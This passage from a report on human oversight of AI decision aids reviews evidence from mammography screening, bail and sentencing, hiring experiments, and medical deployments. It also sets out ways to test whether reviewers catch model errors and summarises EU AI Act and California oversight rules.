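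The county could instead choose the overflow by type of report. State rules already required a formal investigation for some reports, such as allegations of sexual abuse, so a team had less to discuss. A supervisor could handle those alone and leave the difficult ones for the team. The Colorado trial gives some support for this, because the score's benefit there came mostly in cases that teams found uncertain. Giving the supervisor the lowest-scoring reports would be riskier, because the score did not include the new allegation.

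### One radiologist or two

A large Swedish trial shows that an organisation can ration reviewers by score without an obvious loss of quality. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one supported by AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) adds the cancers found later.

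The AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
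| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's standard, which allowed the new procedure to be at most 20% worse, but did not show that it was better. The 44.2% saving is in readings, so the saving in hours would be smaller if radiologists spent longer on each examination with AI.

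The improvement in detection probably didn't come from cutting second readings. Radiologists in the AI group could also see the score, and for examinations that scored 8 or more they could display marks around suspicious areas. The researchers told them to turn on the marks only at the end of their reading. They hoped that seeing the scores would make radiologists more alert where cancer was common and lead to fewer false alarms where it was rare. The trial tested all these changes together, so isolating the effect of allocation would require giving both groups the scores and marks, and cutting second readings in only one.

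The radiologists had instructions to recall women in the highest-scoring group, about 1% of the total, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of that group. Hernström and colleagues see this as evidence that a person should make the final decision, and it does suggest that recalling the whole group automatically would have produced many more false alarms. But 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms, and a less experienced group might have been less willing to overrule the AI.

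Other ways of dividing the work have given different results. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists and cancer detection rose by about 4%, an increase that could be due to chance. In Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each image, a study found that adding AI raised detection by 13.8%. The review gives an average across the three studies but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

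The Swedish researchers could also usually find out which cancers a single radiologist had missed, because the disease was eventually diagnosed and recorded in a cancer registry. Most organisations have no comparable record of their mistakes. If a benefits office copied the Swedish arrangement, with one caseworker for most claims and two for the riskiest, it would have to re-examine a random sample of cleared claims to learn what frauds a second reviewer would have caught.

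## Do scores make reviewers decide more alike?

When one person decides a case alone, the result can depend on who that person is. Giving every reviewer the same score should reduce that dependence. Studies of judges show that decisions move toward the model's recommendations, but judges still differ a great deal in how often and how well they override them. Scores can also make reviewers agree by leading them all to make the same mistakes.

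### How to measure consistency

The most direct method is to give several reviewers the same cases and count how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. If two caseworkers each refused 10% of claims at random, they would still agree on 82% of them. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

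If the two caseworkers agree on 88% of claims, kappa is 0.33, a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

In live work, two people seldom decide the same case. An organisation can instead compare how often each reviewer refuses, releases or investigates, provided it assigns cases more or less at random. Chance alone will make these rates differ somewhat. If identical judges each decided 100 cases and released 80% of defendants on average, about a quarter of the judges would still release fewer than 76% or more than 84%. Similar rates don't prove agreement either, because two judges who each detain 20 of the same 100 defendants might detain entirely different people.

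An organisation can measure how consistently one reviewer decides by repeating a case after the reviewer has had time to forget it. It can also check whether the reviewer's decisions on similar cases change with something irrelevant, such as an upcoming election.

None of these measures of agreement shows whether the decisions are right. Suppose two caseworkers decide the same 100 claims. Without a score, each gets 20 wrong, with no errors in common, so they agree on 60 claims. If both then follow a model that gets 75 of the claims right, they agree on all 100, but each now gets 25 wrong.

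| | No score | Both follow the model |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions by each caseworker | 80 | 75 |
| Claims on which they agree | 60 | 100 |
| Claims that both get wrong | 0 | 25 |

The caseworkers now agree on everything, but they make more mistakes, and the mistakes are harder to find. A supervisor who re-examined every disagreement would have found all the errors before the caseworkers had the model, but would find none now.

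### Judges who see the same recommendation

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. In each case, the judge decided whether the defendant would go free before trial. The judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk of these two kinds of misconduct. The court's rota assigned judges to cases almost at random, so large differences in their decisions probably came from the judges rather than the cases.

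The recommendation influenced judges: release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where it changed from release to detain. But judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. Individual judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. Judges averaged about 600 cases each, so chance is unlikely to explain most of that range. The city had used risk scores since the mid-2000s, so the study can't show whether judges differed even more before then.

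A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release more people in general, or because she disagrees about which people are risky. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate if the algorithm had released the same share, starting with the lowest scores. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it by extrapolating from the judges who released nearly everyone at or below a given score.

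By this measure, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. At least 87% still did worse when the researchers relied less on extrapolation, so the finding is fairly robust. The journal version by Angelova and colleagues reports the same main results.

The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. This estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. It depends on the researchers' calculation that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, compared with 15.9% of those whom judges actually released. That 1.2-point difference is only slightly larger than the standard error of the 14.7% figure.

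The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their advantage seems to have come from information that the algorithm did not use. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Judges' performance was also fairly stable. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, the correlation between performance in the two halves was 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. Years of experience did not predict who did well, though former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

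The weaker judges were less consistent in their own decisions. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct.

Elections had a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Agreement with the model therefore rose and fell for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

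### Being told what to do

A recommendation can influence a judge who already knows the score. Kentucky judges already had a risk prediction for each defendant when, in June 2011, a new policy began recommending that they not require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Decisions not to require money bail rose by half for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk defendants, who had no such recommendation.

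Some of that increase came from the predictions, because the policy also required judges to consider them, which some had not been doing. Albright estimates that judges had used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the change, and that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off. As a check, Albright looked at people with misdemeanour charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a model. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

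Albright's explanation is that recommendations make visible mistakes less damaging to judges. If a released defendant is rearrested, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the people who designed it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) explore a related idea in a theoretical model, where a recommendation acts as a default and rejecting it has a downside for the decision-maker. The Kentucky results fit both accounts, but judges may also have taken the policy as a statement of what legislators wanted.

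### One score, different defendants

The recommendation was the same for all defendants with the same risk level, but Albright (2024), an earlier version of the paper, found that Black defendants benefited less from it than white defendants with identical scores. This was mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation.

A racial gap in lenient bail can appear even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two counties each have 100 moderate-risk defendants, and judges in both grant lenient bail to 30% of them. In the first county 80% of the defendants are white, in the second 40% are, and the rest are Black. If the recommendation raises the lenient rate to 50% in the first county and 35% in the second, the overall rate rises from 30% for both groups to 45% for white defendants and about 39% for Black defendants.

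Virginia courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s to identify nonviolent offenders who could avoid jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores but also systematically departed from the recommendations. The tool did not detectably improve public safety, and it did not reduce incarceration.

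A 2019 version of the paper gives more detailed figures. Offenders who scored just low enough for an alternative sentence were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups were nearly identical, so the cut-off itself created an inconsistency. Judges could use their discretion to reduce it, and they used that discretion freely, as fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

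Some of these overrides reflected a leniency towards young defendants that judges shared. Young defendants tended to get high scores because young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimated in 2019 that the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the rise was 15 points. Forcing judges to comply would have replaced one fairly consistent policy towards young defendants with a harsher one.

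The 2019 version found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps across the state. Gaps did grow in the courts that responded most to the tool, partly because judges there sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Another sentencing study, by Ho, had similarly mixed results. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, AI recommendations led judges to treat men and women more equally, but judges appeared to misapply the advice when it came to race. Ho also concluded that following the recommendations reduces incarceration and reoffending. This may be compatible with the disappointing results in Virginia, because Stevenson and Doleac measured the effect of introducing a tool whose advice judges often rejected.

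### Even-handed people and a biased model

It is hard to tell from court records how much bias a model adds, because judges may already treat groups differently. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, avoided this problem by running a hiring experiment in which they controlled the model's bias. The 528 online participants read a job description and five CVs, then had to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants had four minutes for each decision.

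Participants had to choose three people, so those who avoided the unsuitable candidate always favoured one group by two to one. The table shows how often they favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or computer systems analyst.

| Simulated AI's advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | Equal numbers recommended | 49% |
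| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

The moderate bias either matched the average bias that the researchers had measured in three real language models or reversed its direction. Participants' choices reproduced this moderate bias almost exactly. They resisted severe bias a little, but even people who rated the recommendations as poor made choices quite different from those made without advice.

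Participants also agreed with each other more often. Without advice, two people chosen at random would have favoured the same group about half the time. With advice from a severely biased model, they would have done so about 83% of the time. An employer that measured only agreement would have recorded this shared bias as a large improvement.

The experiment probably exaggerates how readily a recruiter would follow such a model. The four main candidates were equally good, so nobody had to reject a better applicant to agree with the AI. The participants were not choosing their own future colleagues, and the CVs were invented. But real recruiters also face many close decisions. A moderately biased recommendation can look reasonable in each one, and the bias shows only in the pattern across many decisions.

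A University of Washington press release, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), suggests that companies might reduce bias by giving staff an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations. It reports that bias fell by 13% among participants who took the test first. The evidence is thin, because taking the test first changed the overall pattern of choices for high- and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the shift came from participants choosing them less often for low-status jobs, which is less stereotyped but doesn't help the applicants.

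Shared errors also do a different kind of harm from scattered ones. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, independently of one another. Only 0.8% of good applicants will be rejected by all three. If the employers all follow one model that wrongly rejects 20%, that share rises to 20%, even though each employer's error rate is the same as before.

### Why some reviewers follow the model more than others

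Reviewers may differ partly because agreeing with the model costs some of them more than others. Suppose that a reviewer wants to avoid blame, and that people blame reviewers only for wrong decisions. In a yes/no decision, the reviewer should override only if:

chance that the model is wrong > blame for a wrong override ÷ (blame for a wrong override + blame for wrongly following the model)

If reviewers are blamed equally for overriding a correct model and for accepting a wrong one, overriding brings less expected blame once the chance that the model is wrong exceeds 50%. If a wrong override brings three times as much blame, that threshold rises to 75%. A reviewer who thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is wrong would then override it in an office with equal blame, but accept its answer in an office that blames wrong overrides more.

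Doctors may be under pressure to follow AI advice. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on research published in November, which found that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who expects this has a reason to follow advice that seems doubtful, but this finding doesn't establish whether doctors override AI less often as a result.

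Doctors also worry about being held responsible for the AI's own mistakes. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. If such a law protected only doctors who followed the AI, overriding it would look even riskier. Protecting reasonable overrides as well would avoid that.

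Concern about how others will judge them can push reviewers the opposite way. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), 450 freelance workers sorted images, saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answers. An evaluator would help decide who was invited back at double the pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

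| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Answers switched to the AI's recommendation | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers did not become better at choosing when to switch. For every 100 switches they gave up, they lost a net of about 63 correct answers.

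They did this even though Almog had told them that the evaluator had been instructed to judge expected accuracy on the same AI-assisted task. Assuring the evaluator that all the workers had strong records made no difference. The workers seem to have feared looking unsure of their own judgment. When Almog offered to highlight one of their strengths in public feedback, the share who chose confidence in their judgment more than doubled if the feedback would also mention their use of AI.

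Their fear was justified. Almog later asked returning workers to rate others and tied their pay to the accuracy of the person they were matched with. On average, the raters marked people down slightly more for adopting three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong. A manager who praises staff for "independent thinking" could have the same effect, particularly if the office counts how often they override the AI.

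Reviewers may also treat advice differently depending on who they think gave it. In an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos in *PNAS Nexus*, education experts graded the same student work with identical recommended grades, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human grader. When a recommendation was harsher than the expert's own view, the expert raised the grade more if told that the recommendation came from an AI. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, reports that this made the "equity gap" 22% larger in the AI group. The 22% is a relative figure, so it doesn't show how many marks were at stake, but the label must have caused the difference because the advice was identical.

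An office that introduces AI in stages could create this inconsistency by accident, because some reviewers would be checking a colleague's recommendations while others checked a model's. Parker suggests hiding the source until reviewers have given their own judgment. The Department for Work and Pensions goes further and doesn't tell caseworkers that a model referred the request. But reviewers who don't know that a recommendation came from a model can't use what they know about that model's particular weaknesses.

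### When greater consistency is a gain

Greater consistency is an improvement when reviewers differ for reasons nobody would defend, such as an election or a recent case about someone else. A model can help if it is at least as accurate as the reviewers it influences and its errors don't fall mainly on one group. In the bail study, the algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants, and judges released 83%. Following every recommendation would have changed who was released much more than how many, and the estimates suggest that fewer of those released would have missed court or been rearrested.

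It would also have overruled the few judges who did better than the algorithm. When reviewers disagree because one of them has noticed something relevant, making them agree discards that information. Results from child-protection teams in Colorado are another reason not to treat agreement with the score as the goal. Children did better when teams could see the score, even though the teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often.

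An organisation can standardise how much risk it accepts without standardising how reviewers read the evidence. Two judges may both put a defendant's risk at 20% and still disagree about whether that justifies detention. A court can settle this disagreement with a written rule. If one judge puts the risk at 10% and the other at 40%, perhaps because only one has read about the defendant's drug treatment, the court should look at the case again before asking either to defer to the score.

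## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers decide well?

Agreement among reviewers does not show that they are right, and neither does the override rate, which many systems can record automatically. In the two invented offices below, reviewers override 3% of 1,000 yes/no recommendations.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations by the model | 30 | 150 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers overrode | 28 | 5 |
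| Right recommendations that reviewers overrode | 2 | 25 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 4 | 170 |

A manager who looks only at the override rate can't tell Office A from Office B. Office A has an excellent model and careful reviewers. Office B's reviewers override the model almost at random and leave 20 more errors than it would have made alone.

The override rate is more useful when the organisation also knows how often the model is wrong. If reviewers override 3% of recommendations and the model is wrong 15% of the time, they can catch at most a fifth of its errors, even if every override is correct. To judge the decisions more closely, the organisation needs correct answers for at least some cases, or a comparison with decisions made without the model's score.

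### A baseline before launch

An organisation can most easily measure how reviewers decide unaided before it starts showing them a model's scores. It runs the model on incoming cases, hides the output, and records what reviewers decide. It then establishes the right answer for a sample of cases to measure how accurate the reviewers and the model each are alone. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of AI that reads brain scans for signs of Alzheimer's disease, recommends a silent trial of this kind before a hospital uses a model. It recommends following the trial with a comparison of clinicians' errors, review time and extra investigations with and without the AI.

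A baseline is useful even before anyone has established the right answers. Suppose reviewers' decisions differed from the model's hidden recommendations in 12% of cases before launch, and reviewers override 3% of recommendations afterwards. If the cases have not changed, reviewers now accept the model's answer in at least three-quarters of the cases where they would once have decided differently. That could be a great improvement or widespread over-reliance, but the manager knows that the recommendations are changing many decisions.

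Cases, staff and workloads can change at the same time as AI scores are introduced, which makes a before-and-after comparison hard to interpret, as it did in the Polish colonoscopy study. A baseline of unassisted decisions also becomes outdated, and an organisation whose reviewers already use scores can no longer collect one that the scores haven't influenced.

### Seeded cases

Seeded cases directly measure how many of the model's errors reviewers catch. The organisation takes closed cases with settled outcomes, changes the identifying details and attaches a recommendation it knows is right or wrong. It puts them in the ordinary queue and intercepts each one after the reviewer decides but before anyone stops a payment or visits a family.

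Small numbers of seeded cases give very imprecise results. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. The number needed for a given precision is roughly:

number of seeded errors = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the expected catch rate and *d* is the acceptable margin of error. For a rate near 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.01, or about 92 cases. The table shows how long it would take to answer different questions if each case took half an hour.

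| What the organisation wants to know | Seeded errors | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| The team's catch rate, to within 10 points | 92 | 46 |
| The team's catch rate, to within 5 points | 369 | 185 |
| The catch rate of each of ten reviewers, to within 10 points | 920 | 460 |
| Whether a new screen raised the team's rate from 60% to 75% | 300 | 150 |

The last row assumes 150 seeded errors before the change and 150 after it, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. All these figures treat each decision as independent. If a few reviewers make most of the decisions, or everyone sees the same few cases, the true uncertainty is larger.

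With an estimate this imprecise, an organisation may not be able to tell whether review removes more errors than it adds. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 recommendations right, and reviewers override 3% of those, introducing about 29 errors. If they catch 60% of the model's 50 errors, they correct 30, roughly offsetting the ones they introduce. If the true catch rate is 36%, review adds about 10 errors overall, and if it is 81%, review removes about 12. Twenty seeded errors are too few to distinguish between these possibilities, and in a case this close, even 92 would be too few.

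The organisation also needs seeded cases with correct recommendations. Otherwise, a team that rejected every recommendation would get a perfect result. In the same example, an exercise with 92 cases of each kind would take 92 hours.

Seeded cases can also give misleading results that a larger sample does not fix. Reviewers may recognise them, for example because the claimant has no record in another database or never answers the phone. Reviewers who do may take more care than usual or warn their colleagues. A simple check is to ask reviewers afterwards which cases they think were seeded. If they guess much better than chance, the measured catch rate is probably too high.

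Seeded errors may also differ from the model's real ones. In the experiment with companies' emissions reports, people caught mistyped digits far more often than errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. An office that seeded only typing mistakes would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. Copying the model's past errors is better, but the known ones are those somebody noticed, so they are likely to be easier to catch than the rest.

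Adding errors to the queue can make reviewers more alert, because errors become more common. If a team decides 300 cases a week with a model that is wrong 5% of the time, putting all 184 seeded cases into one week would make about 22% of the recommendations in the queue wrong. Spreading them over half a year would raise the share only to about 6%, so reviewers would work under nearly normal conditions.

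A seeded case should also go through the team's normal procedure. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on professionals' relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected, and that AI may discourage professionals from asking one another for advice. If that is right, a test that isolates each reviewer could miss both the errors a colleague would have caught and the loss of that advice.

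### A blind second review

A second review uses real cases, so it avoids the problem of artificial errors. Another reviewer decides a sample of completed cases without seeing the score, the first decision or the first reviewer's notes, and a third person settles any disagreements. Hiding the score is essential because two people who both follow a wrong recommendation will agree.

The sample should draw separately on accepted and overridden recommendations. With an override rate of 3%, a random sample of 200 decisions would contain only about six overrides, too few to judge whether reviewers' overrides are generally sound.

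Suppose reviewers accepted 9,700 of 10,000 recommendations and overrode 300. The organisation re-examines 150 of the accepted recommendations and finds that 6 led to a wrong decision. It also re-examines 50 of the overrides and finds that 20 were wrong.

| | Accepted | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 9,700 | 300 |
| Decisions re-examined | 150 | 50 |
| Wrong decisions found | 6 (4%) | 20 (40%) |
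| Estimated wrong decisions in total | 388 | 120 |

The estimated error rate is 508 in 10,000, or about 5%. Dividing the 26 errors found by the 200 cases re-examined would give 13%, which is too high because overrides make up a far larger share of the sample than of ordinary work.

If these are yes/no decisions, the table can also be used to calculate a catch rate, the share of the model's errors that reviewers corrected. Reviewers followed the model into error in an estimated 388 cases and rightly overrode it in 180, so they caught 180 of its 568 errors, or about 32%. But the estimate of 388 is based on six cases. Allowing for chance in that estimate alone, the catch rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 55%.

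Blind review by a second person tends to miss errors that the whole office shares. Two reviewers with the same training may overlook the same forged document, and a third person who sees only their disagreements will never learn of it. Seeded cases can reveal some of these errors because their correct answers come from outside the review.

Together, the two methods take a small share of reviewers' time. For a team with 150 reviewer hours a week, 184 seeded cases, 200 second reviews and about 30 third reviews would take just over 200 hours, or about 5% of the team's time over half a year.

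### Withholding the score at random

Neither method shows whether the score improves reviewers' decisions. To find out, the organisation can hide the score in a randomly chosen share of live cases and compare the results with those from cases where reviewers see it. Unlike a comparison with last year, this gives both groups the same reviewers, workload and mix of cases, apart from chance differences.

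The choice of what to randomise matters most when the same people appear in more than one case. In the Colorado child-protection trial, each child was the subject of 2.2 reports on average, so Grimon and Mills kept each household in one group throughout. They randomised mothers because some households changed members.

Douglas County instead randomised its tool by team and day, so a family's score could be hidden in March and shown in May. If each report has a 50% chance of a visible score, 75% of families reported twice will have had their score shown at least once, rising to 88% of those reported three times. The comparison group of families whose scores were never shown therefore shrinks as families are reported again. An earlier decision can also affect a later one, because an investigation in March is part of the family's history by May. Grimon and Mills note that this design, along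 with disruption from Covid, left the Douglas County study too small to detect effects on children's later outcomes.

Randomising by day has another drawback even when nobody returns, because an unusual day, such as one with half the staff absent, affects only one group. Randomising by case spreads such days across both groups, and is enough if each person appears only once. If people appear more than once, the software can apply a fixed random rule to the claimant's or household's identity number, so that every new case from them gets the same treatment. Partners and other connected people may need a shared number, because a caseworker who sees one partner's score learns something about the other's claim.

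The Colorado trial shows how to build this into routine work. Every report was looked up in the same interface, which displayed scores for only one of two groups of households. The teams knew about the trial but otherwise worked as usual. Grimon and Mills then compared everyone in the two groups, whether or not a team had looked at the score, so the teams' reasons for looking could not distort the result.

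Randomisation can still go wrong. In Grimon and Mills's study, a coding error made some households' chances of assignment depend on the number of siblings, so they had to adjust their analysis. An organisation should store each assignment and check early that the two groups look alike.

Withholding scores by household can also miss some of the tool's effects, because the same reviewers handle both groups. If seeing scores teaches a team to pay more attention to family history, the team may do so for every family, and the comparison will understate the benefit. If seeing scores makes reviewers careless, the harm may likewise spread to cases without scores. To detect such effects, an organisation would have to withhold the tool from whole teams or offices, and from enough of them that one unusual office doesn't determine the result.

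Some managers will object to withholding the score, and they have good reason to object once good evidence shows that it helps. Before then, nobody knows whether the group with the score or the group without it is better off. An organisation can also hide the score in only 5% or 10% of cases, but it will then wait longer for a clear answer.

### Following up cases that nobody acted on

Live comparisons need an outcome that is recorded whatever the reviewer decides, or they run into the missing-outcome problem. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which exist whether or not a social worker visited.

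The researchers matched children to the records by name, date of birth and sex. They requested records from the whole state in case families had moved, and 14% of the matched hospital visits were outside the county. They also left out visits from the first 30 days after each child entered the trial. An investigator who finds an untreated illness may send the child to a doctor, and counting that visit as harm would make a good decision look bad.

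A benefits office could similarly check cleared claims against later tax records or another agency's findings. These records will miss some fraud, but the office can still fairly compare claims reviewed with and without a score if the records miss the same proportion of fraud in both groups. If no independent record exists, the office has to investigate a random sample of cleared claims itself.

Following up on outcomes is slow and rarely shows whether a particular decision was wrong. A child may break an arm at a playground after a sound decision to close a report, or come to no visible harm after a careless one. Follow-up works for comparing large groups, so it is better suited to judging a tool or procedure than judging an individual caseworker.

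### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human review, but its main duties on the subject do not yet apply. These duties cover "high-risk" systems, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. They will apply to stand-alone systems like these from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026 until lawmakers amended the Act in July.

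Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems and their interfaces so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system operates. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for the follow-up described above. For example, checking a score that predicts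 removal from home within two years requires records that last longer than two years.

The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not rewrite either article, but it lets the Commission limit the requirements of Article 14 for some regulated products if other EU law already gives at least the same protection. It also weakened Article 4, which covers AI literacy in general. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

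None of these provisions explicitly requires evidence that reviewers catch errors. Article 14 comes closest, because it is hard to claim that people can oversee a system "effectively" without testing whether they do. But it governs design, so a provider might satisfy it with a clear screen and a working override button. Article 26 requires organisations to monitor the AI system, which they could read as covering only the model.

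Technical standards could make the requirement more concrete. The European Parliament reports that only one of the standards for high-risk AI was ready by October 2026, and it concerns providers' quality management. Providers could act without waiting for a standard. If their instructions told deployers to test reviewers with seeded cases, Article 26 would seem to make that compulsory. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a proposal for hospitals, lists physicians' overrides among the things to monitor after launch, along with false positives, false negatives and staff training. Overrides are worth tracking alongside the error figures, which help to interpret them.

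California's law, SB 947 (the No Robo Bosses Act), is narrower. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog article that draws on law firms' analyses, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, the person's work or interviews with witnesses. Employers can't use output that the reviewer fails to corroborate or judges misleading.

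This is more specific than the EU's rules about what a reviewer must do in each case, and looking for separate evidence is a sensible way to avoid rubber-stamping. It works less well if that evidence comes from the same source as the AI's output. For example, a manager's evaluation adds little if it is based on the productivity figures that produced the score. Similarly, a radiologist and an AI may both be reacting to the same shadow.

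The duties that SmarterArticles describes do not include training reviewers or measuring how often they catch errors. Penalties go up to $500 per violation, and only public authorities can enforce the law. The article also recalls reports that Amazon's software automatically generated dismissals at a Baltimore warehouse, where about 300 full-time workers had lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year. Amazon responded in 2019 that supervisors could override the system, but this does not show how often they did so or whether they were right.

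An organisation can therefore formally comply without knowing whether its reviewers decide well. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart shows who is responsible, but results from seeded cases and second reviews would be much better evidence of competence and might also be useful in a dispute. Breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU AI Act*, a guide for hospitals by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026).

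### What organisations do after launch

Most of the evidence on practice comes from medicine, and it suggests that organisations give reviewers less attention once a tool is in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an unnamed review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch.

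Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live goes further than the finding. Researchers may not have described everything their hospitals did, and informal oversight would not count. With only 12 studies, finding none would also be compatible with up to about a quarter of hospitals having such a mechanism, even if the studies were a random sample of deployments.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, cites a larger survey with seemingly better results. In this national sample, 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, but most of those had no continuous check for drift, the gradual change in a model's performance as patients and practices change. The two findings can both be true, because one concerns monitoring of the AI and the other concerns a continuing role for clinicians.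 Neither shows how many hospitals measure whether clinicians catch the AI's mistakes.

Evidence about patient outcomes is even scarcer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A hospital that buys one of the others can't look up whether doctors make better decisions with it, so the hospital would have to find out for itself.

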